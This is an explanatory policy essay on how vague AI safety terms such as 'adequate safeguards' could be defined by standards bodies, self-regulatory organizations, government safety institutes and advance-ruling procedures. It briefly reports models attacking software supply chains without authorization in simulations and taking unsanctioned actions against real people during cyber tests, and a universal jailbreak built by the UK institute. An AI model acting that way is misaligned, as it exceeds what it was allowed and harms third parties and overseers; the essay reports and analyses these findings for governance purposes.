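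It is difficult to choose which agency should supervise an industry body. The SEC knows how to oversee such bodies but can't judge a test for biological weapons. Thomas prefers to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Cato prefers several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. Specialists would write better definitions, but a word like "adequate" could then mean different things for biology and hacking, which may be acceptable because the risks differ too.

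Thomas also suggests that, before Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to set up a provisional body, since the act can exempt some voluntary industry agreements from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed its approved standards. That would make the standards binding in practice for companies that want federal contracts, though the next president could drop the arrangement.

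### The proposals so far

Thomas first argued for a supervised body in Lawfare in April 2026, and Google proposed a version in June. In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded body that would test the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He wanted federal oversight of the body and independent technical experts on its board. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as supporters.

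Bessent helped develop a plan for a body under the SEC, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Fortune (2026) wrote that the plan used the SEC because no other agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That can't be quite right, because Congress gave FERC similar authority over electricity in 2005.

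Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies plan to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies model it on FINRA, but without an agency overseeing it or a law requiring developers to join, it would be closer to the Forum.

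The plan has critics on several sides. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Conservatives have objected to FINRA itself as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that phrase but defends the model for AI.

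OpenAI also wants legislation. Its head of global affairs wrote in September that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

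| Test | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Supervised body like FINRA or NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None, unless a developer adopts its definitions | None without a law | Binds members once the agency approves |
| Expertise | Strong, but borrowed from members | Probably strong | Strong if it can pay for staff |
| Independence | Weak: members fund it and hold every board seat | Doubtful: three developers are designing it | Better, with an independent majority and a supervisor |
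| Open procedure | Publishes reports, but takes no public requests for rulings | Not yet known | Public comment on rules and major interpretations |
| Court review | Only if somebody sues a developer | Only if somebody sues a developer | Yes, after the agency's decision |
| Speed | Probably weeks or months | Not yet known | From days to several years |

The Standards Authority could become influential without legal power. If the three companies publish standards and certify the auditors who apply them, auditors in Illinois may have no other "generally accepted" standards to use when the state's audit requirement begins.

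## Can technical standards supply the missing definitions?

The AI companies' planned Standards Authority would follow a long-established practice. Engineers have used voluntary standards for more than a century to turn words like "safe" into requirements for wall thicknesses and test pressures.

AI standards could similarly define the tests that a safety commitment relies on and set how much allowance a developer must make for uncertainty. But no published standard defines "adequate safeguards" for the most capable models. Existing standards mostly describe how a company should manage AI, and the company still decides how much risk to accept.

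### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Publishing a technical standard doesn't oblige anybody to follow it, but it can acquire legal effect in three ways.

A law can adopt a technical standard. EU chemicals law, for example, limits the release of nickel from jewelry onto the skin. Posts for pierced ears must release less than 0.2 micrograms per square centimeter per week. Lawmakers set this limit but left engineers to decide how to measure the release. Companies must use test methods from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), under a provision that the Court of Justice quotes in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024).

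A law can also reward companies that follow a standard. In the EU, a harmonized standard is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the Official Journal. If a toy maker follows one, the authorities must presume that the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that a product doesn't comply. The maker can use another method, but then it has to prove compliance itself.

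Finally, a court can treat a standard as evidence of what is reasonable. A builder in Dublin laid the floors of a youth center on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. Irish law required the rock to be of "merchantable quality", meaning as fit and durable as a buyer could reasonably expect. The court interpreted that phrase partly by looking at a standard for crushed rock. Samples from the building failed the standard, particularly on sulfur, and the builder won.

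Ireland's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice about the standard. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonized standard is part of EU law and that the court can therefore interpret one. It reasoned that the Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference, even though a private organization had written the text and companies could comply in other ways. But the standard did not determine how or when a party to a contract dispute had to prove that the rock was defective, and the presumption of compliance did not settle whether the rock was of merchantable quality.

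The engineers who write a European AI standard therefore won't have final authority over its meaning. A developer that followed the standard would be in a strong position against the Commission, but a customer could still sue and rely on later tests.

### Europe's AI standards are late and cover other systems

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk AI systems. If a harmonized standard specified how large a safety margin developers must add to their test results, and a developer added that margin, the burden would be on the Commission to prove that the developer had still broken the Act.

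The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, confirms that the Code of Practice doesn't create this presumption. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

No harmonized standard covers general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards fail to appear, but it has to ask the standards organizations first.

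Those organizations have been working on standards for high-risk systems. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international standards didn't cover.

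In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus.

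The committee's first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it gained legal effect on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision listing it. The others were still in development that month. The missing standards were one reason the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of the key terms in its standards, but this overview won't supply official definitions. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it contains no guidance or requirements and won't lead to a presumption of compliance.

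### A committee that answers questions

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a much older code and a regular procedure for explaining it. ASME published its first boiler code in 1915, after disasters such as the 1905 explosion that killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory. Most US states now require boilers or pressure vessels to follow some version of the code.

The code turns "strong enough" into a calculation. For a simple cylinder, the minimum wall thickness is:

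$$t = \frac{PR}{SE - 0.6P}$$

Here P is the pressure, R is the inside radius, S is the stress the code allows in the metal, and E is a number for how far the engineer may trust the welds. Suppose a vessel with an inside radius of 500 mm has to hold 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure. For a common steel, S is 138 megapascals, the steel's minimum tensile strength divided by 3.5. The wall must then be at least 3.6 mm thick if the manufacturer fully X-rays the main welds (E = 1), or 5.2 mm if it doesn't X-ray them at all (E = 0.7).

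So a manufacturer that hasn't checked for flaws has to build as though they were there. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated weak evidence about the model's autonomy as a reason to leave out a safeguard. An AI standard could include a penalty like E even while the tests are poor.

The factor of 3.5 is also a choice. ASME used 4 until 1999 and lowered it after long experience with better steels and inspection.

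When the code is unclear, a user can send ASME an inquiry:

1. The user identifies the paragraph and writes a question narrow enough to answer with "yes" or "no". It should come with background and a proposed reply.
2. Volunteer engineers who work on that part of the code consider the question and vote on a reply. They won't act as consultants or approve a particular company's design.
3. ASME publishes the question and the answer. Somebody who objects can appeal, and the committee can reconsider if it gets new information.

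In the Hydrolevel affair, a competitor's executive helped draft a question that damaged a rival, and the subcommittee's chairman was able to answer it "unofficially" without consulting the other members. Votes and publication make that harder to repeat.

ASME calls the answer an interpretation. It explains the existing words and can't add a requirement. If the words don't express what the committee meant, the committee has to revise the code as well. A "code case" sets out an alternative to the existing rules or covers something new, such as an alloy the code doesn't mention. Companies don't have to use a code case, but those that do must follow all of its terms. ASME publishes a new edition of the code every two years and can issue code cases between editions.

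The NRC makes much of the code compulsory for reactors, but it reviews code cases separately. Its regulatory guides list the cases it accepts, some with conditions, and its regulations make those conditions binding on any operator that uses the case. Code case N-513, for example, lets an operator temporarily keep certain flawed pipes in service if calculations show that they will hold. The NRC accepted one version on condition that the operator make the repair at the next scheduled outage. It has told operators to use interpretations with caution because the regulations don't adopt them. An interpretation from ASME's committee is good evidence of what the code means, but an NRC inspector can disagree with it.

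An AI regulator could treat new tests the same way. A developer with a new test for autonomy could ask for something like a code case, and the regulator might accept the test on condition that outside experts repeat it.

### Does any AI standard define an outcome?

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers how a company manages AI, requiring it to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, choose controls, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

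Anthropic obtained a certificate under this standard in January 2025. The certificate means that an auditor found the required processes in place, but it doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to jailbreak Claude. Two companies could both be certified even if one required 20 hours of outside testing before a release and the other required 200.

ISO/IEC 42001 can still have legal effect. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, made compliance with the standard part of a possible defense for companies whose systems discriminated in decisions such as hiring. SB 53 treats national and international standards much like industry best practices, so a large developer only has to describe how it approaches incorporating them.

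The European Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act, and asked for a new one, which became EN 18286. It follows the Act more closely, but it is another management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as giving companies a framework for governance, documentation and "life cycle control".

ISO's newer work is similar so far. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A series on testing is more promising because it includes a project on red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. A common method would at least let outsiders compare two developers' results.

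The same is true outside AI. ISO 14971, which medical device makers have used for decades, requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the acceptable level.

EU legislators tried to define "adequate" themselves for the AI Omnibus's ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. If a system isn't intended to generate such content but foreseeably could, the ban applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification.

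That is more useful than the word alone, because the company has to demonstrate something and knows roughly what kind of attacker to plan for. But lawyers will still argue about what "sufficiently" means. A technical standard could help by specifying the test, although Article 40's presumption of conformity doesn't extend to banned practices, so passing the test would only be evidence of compliance.

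### Four objections

**Standards take too long.** The European Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes it expects to cut this to four years. On that faster schedule, a standard begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be ready about now. The proposal would also allow interim documents and more use of outside specifications, and clarify when the Commission can write its own. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to it.

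A better approach, suggested by code cases, might be to settle the burden of proof in the standard's main text and put specific tests in supplements that a committee can replace in months.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the JTC 21 committee came from companies or consultancies. Until the first drafts went out for public comment, people needed insider access or had to piece together a lot from minutes to get a clear picture of the committee's work, according to the AI Standards Hub. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, took up a complaint from a group that had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November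 27, she asked the Commission to act.

The standards organizations can reply that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes. This is fair, but ANEC can only comment, while national standards bodies vote. The public controls are probably a stronger reply. The Commission checks each standard against the Act before listing it, and a national government or the European Parliament can object formally, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the listing. These checks work well against a standard that contradicts the law, but less well against one that leaves every hard choice to the company, because an open-ended law permits that.

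**People have to pay to read technical standards.** In 2018 two nonprofits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonized standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, and the EU's lower court agreed, noting that sales are a vital source of funding for standards bodies. The Court of Justice overturned that decision in Public.Resource.Org. It reasoned that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because they are part of EU law, as it had held in James Elliott. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit had ruled in 2023 that one of the same nonprofits could post standards that regulators had written into law.

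The European judgment gives people access to harmonized standards, but copyright is "not in question", according to CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024), and ISO can go on selling ISO/IEC 42001. According to the EU advisory body EESC (2026), a Commission official told a hearing in March that the Court wants standards to be public, free and accessible. The October proposal would put them in free online repositories. Someone will have to replace the lost sales revenue, and if companies do, they may gain more influence over the standards committees.

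The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to measure the important things yet. ASME could standardize the thickness of boiler walls because engineers understood steel and had seen many boilers fail. If a committee wrote down today's best test for autonomy, developers might train their models to pass it, and a pass would protect them legally for as long as the standard lasted.

But standards can be useful before the measurements are good. They can specify how developers report tests, who counts as an outside expert, and what a developer must assume if it hasn't tested. As with nickel, legislators would have to set the limit themselves.

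### The standards bodies compared

| Test | CEN-CENELEC | ISO | ASME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Presumption of compliance once the Commission lists a standard; none yet for general-purpose models | None unless a law or contract adopts the text | Code binds where a law adopts it; replies to inquiries are persuasive |
| Expertise | Broad, but built up around high-risk systems | Broad; strongest on management | Strong on pressure equipment, none on AI |
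| Independence | Many company experts, with checks by the Commission | Many company experts; national bodies vote | Many industry engineers, with limits on any one interest group |
| Open procedure | Public comment on drafts, but committee work is hard to follow | Comment through national bodies; final texts cost money | Published replies and a right of appeal |
| Court review | The Court of Justice can interpret harmonized standards | Only if a dispute turns on the standard | A court can review the regulation that adopts the code |
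| Speed | About six years on average | Usually several years | Probably weeks or months for an inquiry |

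## What authority do government AI safety institutes have?

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have no authority to decide what a developer's safety framework means. They do have experience testing frontier models, which a standards committee can lack when it agrees on a definition. Both institutes examined GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

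### Two testing bodies without statutes

The British government set up its institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of testing new types of AI to inform regulation, and made clear that it was not a regulator. Ministers created it inside a government department without an act of Parliament, and could close it without one. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research.

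The institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Microsoft. It can publish its findings, but it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes guidelines and voluntary standards but doesn't regulate AI developers. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and redirected it in June 2025. It still has no statute of its own, so a bill would "codify" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before and after release.

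### The UK's five steps

In February 2025 the UK institute published a method for evaluating safeguards against misuse, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer writes down what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions. It can take these requirements from its own safety framework or usage policy. In the institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from being able to.
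2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop users from getting harmful answers, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the method.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include attacks by experts, tests on existing sets of requests, and automated attacks. Third parties should produce the evidence or assess what the developer has produced.
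4. **Plan to test again.** New jailbreaks appear after release.
5. **Decide whether all this is sufficient.** The developer writes a justification that the safeguards satisfy the requirements and will continue to. The institute recommends showing it to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

The fifth step defines sufficient safeguards as those that satisfy the requirements from the first step. But the developer wrote those requirements and may have copied them from the same framework whose vague terms needed defining. If a company had promised to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it could use that phrase as its requirement in step one, and step five would not clarify what the phrase means.

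The method is still useful if the developer takes the first step seriously. Read literally, the institute's sample requirement allows no working jailbreaks, so GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed it. OpenAI would have needed a looser requirement, such as stopping criminals with less than 50 hours to spend. A reviewer could then have asked why 50 hours was enough.

The AI Security Institute expected to update the method as the field advanced. Its list of safeguards research up to November 23, 2026, includes new jailbreaking techniques and studies of monitors, but no replacement for the principles.

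### Putting a number on "sufficient"

Three months after the principles, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom were at the institute, worked through the steps for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In their version, safeguards are sufficient if they keep the expected harm from misuse below a threshold.

They estimate the yearly harm from one route to disaster as

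$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to work, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who works for time *t* succeeds. Safeguards reduce *p(t)* by wasting the attacker's time. If an attack takes 20 weeks with an unrestricted model and jailbreaking adds another 10, many people will give up before the 30 weeks are over. The developer estimates the lost time by paying experts to attack the safeguards and recording how long they need.

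Suppose there are ten attempts a year and a successful one kills 1,000 people on average. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

| Situation | Average chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model available | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Model without safeguards | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Model with safeguards | 4 in 10,000 | 4 |

The safeguarded model adds three expected deaths a year. Its safeguards are sufficient if the threshold, T, is five and insufficient if T is one. Clymer and colleagues don't give T a value, so the developer has to derive it by converting the risk levels in its own framework into numbers. The AI Security Institute's blog post on the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, says that some developers may need stricter thresholds than others but doesn't specify which.

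Most of the inputs are also expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and I would treat the arithmetic above with at least as much caution.

Their proposed rule for after release may be more useful. The developer keeps paying people to attack its safeguards, and has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access once the estimated risk is on course to exceed T. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed T after a universal jailbreak appeared. They admit that one month is arbitrary, and that the approach doesn't suit harms an attacker could cause within days.

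*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence and show which attackers a deployment can withstand. It also recommends judging each way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If experts agreed on such levels, a law could require a particular level by name.

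### The American drafts

In January 2025, before its change of name, the US institute released the second public draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Broadly, the draft recommends that developers anticipate misuse, decide how much risk they will tolerate, measure the risk and put proportionate safeguards in place before release. Like "sufficient", "proportionate" is ambiguous, and the developer decides what it means. The draft doesn't cover accidental harms. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, accepted that one document can't cover everything but warned that developers shouldn't neglect the risks it omits.

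CAISI's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks covers how to choose, run and report a test. It would have been relevant to OpenAI's use of TerminalBench as a proxy for autonomy, but it doesn't set a passing score.

### How voluntary guidance becomes a benchmark

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework shows how widely a voluntary document can spread. NIST published it in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies. It lists the results a security program should achieve, such as detecting intrusions and recovering from them, and lets each organization decide how fully to achieve them.

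Governments and companies then gave it legal consequences:

- In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, which made it compulsory for them.
- Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defense against certain lawsuits over data breaches. A company qualifies if its security program "reasonably conforms" to the NIST framework or another listed one.
- SolarWinds, a software company, stated publicly that it followed the framework. After a major hack, the SEC sued it for fraud in 2023, alleging that this and other security claims were misleading. A judge let part of the case proceed, mainly over the company's statements about passwords and access controls, and the SEC dropped it in 2025.

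A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does something similar for AI. It lets a company avoid liability for a violation it finds through its own internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI.

A legislature could adopt the UK principles in the same way, but the principles are circular. A developer could follow all five steps by setting itself an easy requirement, documenting it carefully and meeting it. Ohio's law has a milder version of this problem, since lawyers can argue about "reasonably conforms" much as they used to argue about "reasonable security". Referring to guidance in a law does little to settle what a term means unless the guidance sets some requirements of its own.

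### Two proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI's director would license and oversee independent verification organizations, and every large developer would have to hire at least one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's new law also creates designated verifiers, but hiring one is voluntary.

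According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase the draft defines. A verifier would therefore judge the framework against a statutory definition, whereas California's SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own wording. After *Loper Bright*, federal judges would have the final say on what the definition means unless Congress delegated that decision to CAISI.

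According to Roll Call, CAISI would also write guidelines and standards, which would remain voluntary. But its control over licenses could make the guidelines binding in practice, even if CAISI never issued an order to a developer. A verifier might follow the guidelines for fear of losing its license, and a developer would then have to satisfy the verifier.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus license fees, and let it pay technical experts more. But CAISI's authority would end three years after enactment. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers could spend most of those three years learning how CAISI and the verifiers interpret the law before both lose their role.

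Trahan's office argues that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. That is plausible, but developers would still choose and hire the verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the current reliance on assessors picked by the companies and proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding.

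While the act was still a draft, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republican Representative Chip Roy also objected, calling the overriding of state laws a "non-starter". Later in June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte then helped introduce the FRONTIER Act in July. None of these had become law by early December.

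Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

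Under Anthropic's version, the government would have less control over who assesses developers, and a judge would decide what counts as "imminent". That standard is hard to meet, because a universal jailbreak might make a catastrophe much more likely without anybody being able to show that one was about to happen.

| Test | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI today | CAISI under the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
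| Legal power | None over developers | None over developers | Licenses verifiers; its guidelines stay voluntary |
| Expertise | Strong, with a large technical staff | Strong, but with much less money | Probably stronger, with more money and higher pay |
| Independence | No stake in sales, but needs developers' cooperation and answers to ministers | Similar, and the commerce secretary can reorganize it | A legal basis, but still inside the Commerce Department |
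| Open procedure | Publishes methods and many findings; no procedure for requesting a ruling | Public comment on draft guidance; no procedure for requesting a ruling | Depends on how it runs licensing |
| Court review | No binding decision to review | No binding decision to review | Probably, for decisions on licenses |
| Speed | Can test before release | Can test before release | Verifiers assess developers continuously |

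### Can the institutes judge companies they depend on?

If the UK institute had announced that its jailbreak proved GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards insufficient, California's attorney general could have cited the announcement against OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers might have advised giving the institute less access next time. Reporting how many hours the jailbreak took and the type of attack poses less risk to the institute's relationship with OpenAI.

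Developers seem to tolerate unflattering results. The institute went on to test GPT-5.5, and in September it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The testing also helps companies find weaknesses before criminals do. But a verdict that a company has broken its promise would carry a legal risk that these findings mostly don't, and nobody knows how developers would react to one.

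The institute can also have its own interest in how a term is interpreted. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It changed its procedures afterwards. If it had also been responsible for deciding whether containment was "adequate", it would have been judging its own work.

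British policy has moved towards compulsory access. In July 2025, a minister who was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers replied only that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The government's May 2026 legislative program contained no separate AI bill. But that October, according to Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

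A legal power to access models would make the government less dependent on invitations, but it wouldn't settle what "sufficient" means. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats these as separate gaps. It lists defining harms and acceptable risks first, then the lack of legal powers to access models.

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported in July that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The government testers could then stay out of enforcement. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board similarly investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions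 out of lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can generally use the facts its investigators collected. Under a comparable rule for AI, a court could learn that a jailbreak took ten hours without hearing the safety institute's opinion on whether ten hours was enough.

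## Can a developer get an official answer before release?

Safety institutes test models before release, but they don't tell a developer what its framework requires. In other industries, a company can describe its plans to a government agency and ask for a written answer before acting. Several American agencies have offered this for decades, though some commit to their answers much more firmly than others.

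### Five kinds of advance answer

The weakest commitments come from agency staff. In a no-action letter, SEC staff write that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts a company has described. The SEC warns that the staff can change their position later. The staff sometimes let other companies with substantially similar facts rely on a letter.

A business review letter from the Justice Department's antitrust division is similar. The department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, according to the Department of Justice's *28 CFR § 50.6 Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, so the division states in the letter only whether it currently intends to sue, and it remains free to sue later. But it has never brought a criminal case against a company that had disclosed everything and been told the division didn't intend to act. AI companies worried about antitrust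 limits on safety talks could already use this procedure.

A company can get advice from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) commissioners or from its staff. If the commissioners give the advice, they promise not to proceed against a company that relies on it in good faith, provided that the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly if they withdraw the advice. The FTC's rules, reposted in CustomsMobile's *Advisory Opinions*, include no such promise for staff advice.

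Congress went further for health care in 1996 by letting companies ask the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) whether a deal is legal. It did so because paying for referrals of patients whose treatment the federal government funds is a crime, and an illegal payment can look much like an ordinary business deal. HHS OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs* explains that an opinion legally binds the department and the company that requested it, but no other agency. An unfavorable opinion leaves the company without protection but doesn't prohibit the deal.

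Taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling on how it will tax a transaction. The IRS can revoke a ruling, but usually not retroactively if the taxpayer relied on it in good faith and the facts and the law haven't changed.

| Procedure | Whom it binds | Who may rely on it | Published? | Fee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letter | Nobody | The requester, sometimes others | Yes | None | No deadline |
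| IRS letter ruling | The IRS, within limits | The requester | Yes, without names | $43,700, less for small taxpayers | Typically 180 days; fast track 12 weeks |
| HHS OIG opinion | The department and the requester | The requester | Yes, without names | About $5,000 to $10,000, sometimes more | 60 days, with pauses |
| FTC opinion | The FTC for past reliance, if the commissioners gave it | The requester | Yes, with names | None in the rules | No deadline in the rules |
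| Business review letter | Nobody | Companies that joined the request | Yes, with the request | None in the rules | Target of 60 to 90 days for some requests |

The last target comes from the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* and applies to joint ventures and exchanges of business information if the companies submit a long list of documents at the start.

Companies don't necessarily use these procedures. The FTC's online library lists 387 advisory opinions on competition and consumer protection combined. Parisi (2025), in *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions*, found only 134 on competition, 119 of them about health care. The other 15 dated from 1984 to 2013. He thinks companies have little incentive to ask because the opinions give them weak protection and the FTC has broad discretion to refuse. Many of the health care requests were about whether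 an exemption for nonprofit institutions covered a particular purchase. This kind of procedure seems to suit narrow questions that keep coming up.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to spin off a division as a separate business without triggering a tax bill, and asks the IRS for a letter ruling. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets out the procedure for 2026:

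1. **Facts.** The company describes the transaction, its business reasons and every material fact. It attaches the contracts and signs under penalty of perjury.
2. **Question.** The IRS prefers the company to write out the exact ruling it wants. It also strongly encourages the company to discuss any legal authority against its position.
3. **First contact.** An official calls within 21 days and may suggest minor changes that would lead to a favorable answer. If the official asks for more information, the company normally has another 21 days to provide it. If it misses the deadline, the IRS closes the request, and the company must pay again to reopen it.
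4. **Draft answer.** The company is entitled to one meeting. The official then tells it the conclusion orally, and may ask it to draft the ruling.
5. **Withdrawal.** If the answer is unfavorable, the company has ten days to withdraw the request before the IRS issues the ruling.
6. **Publication.** The IRS publishes the ruling with identifying details removed. The company proposes what to remove.
7. **Conditions.** When the IRS later examines the company's tax return, it checks that the stated facts were accurate and that the company did substantially what it had proposed. If not, the company can lose its protection retroactively.

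The IRS won't rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, so the company has to know roughly what it intends to do.

### What happens when the staff stop answering?

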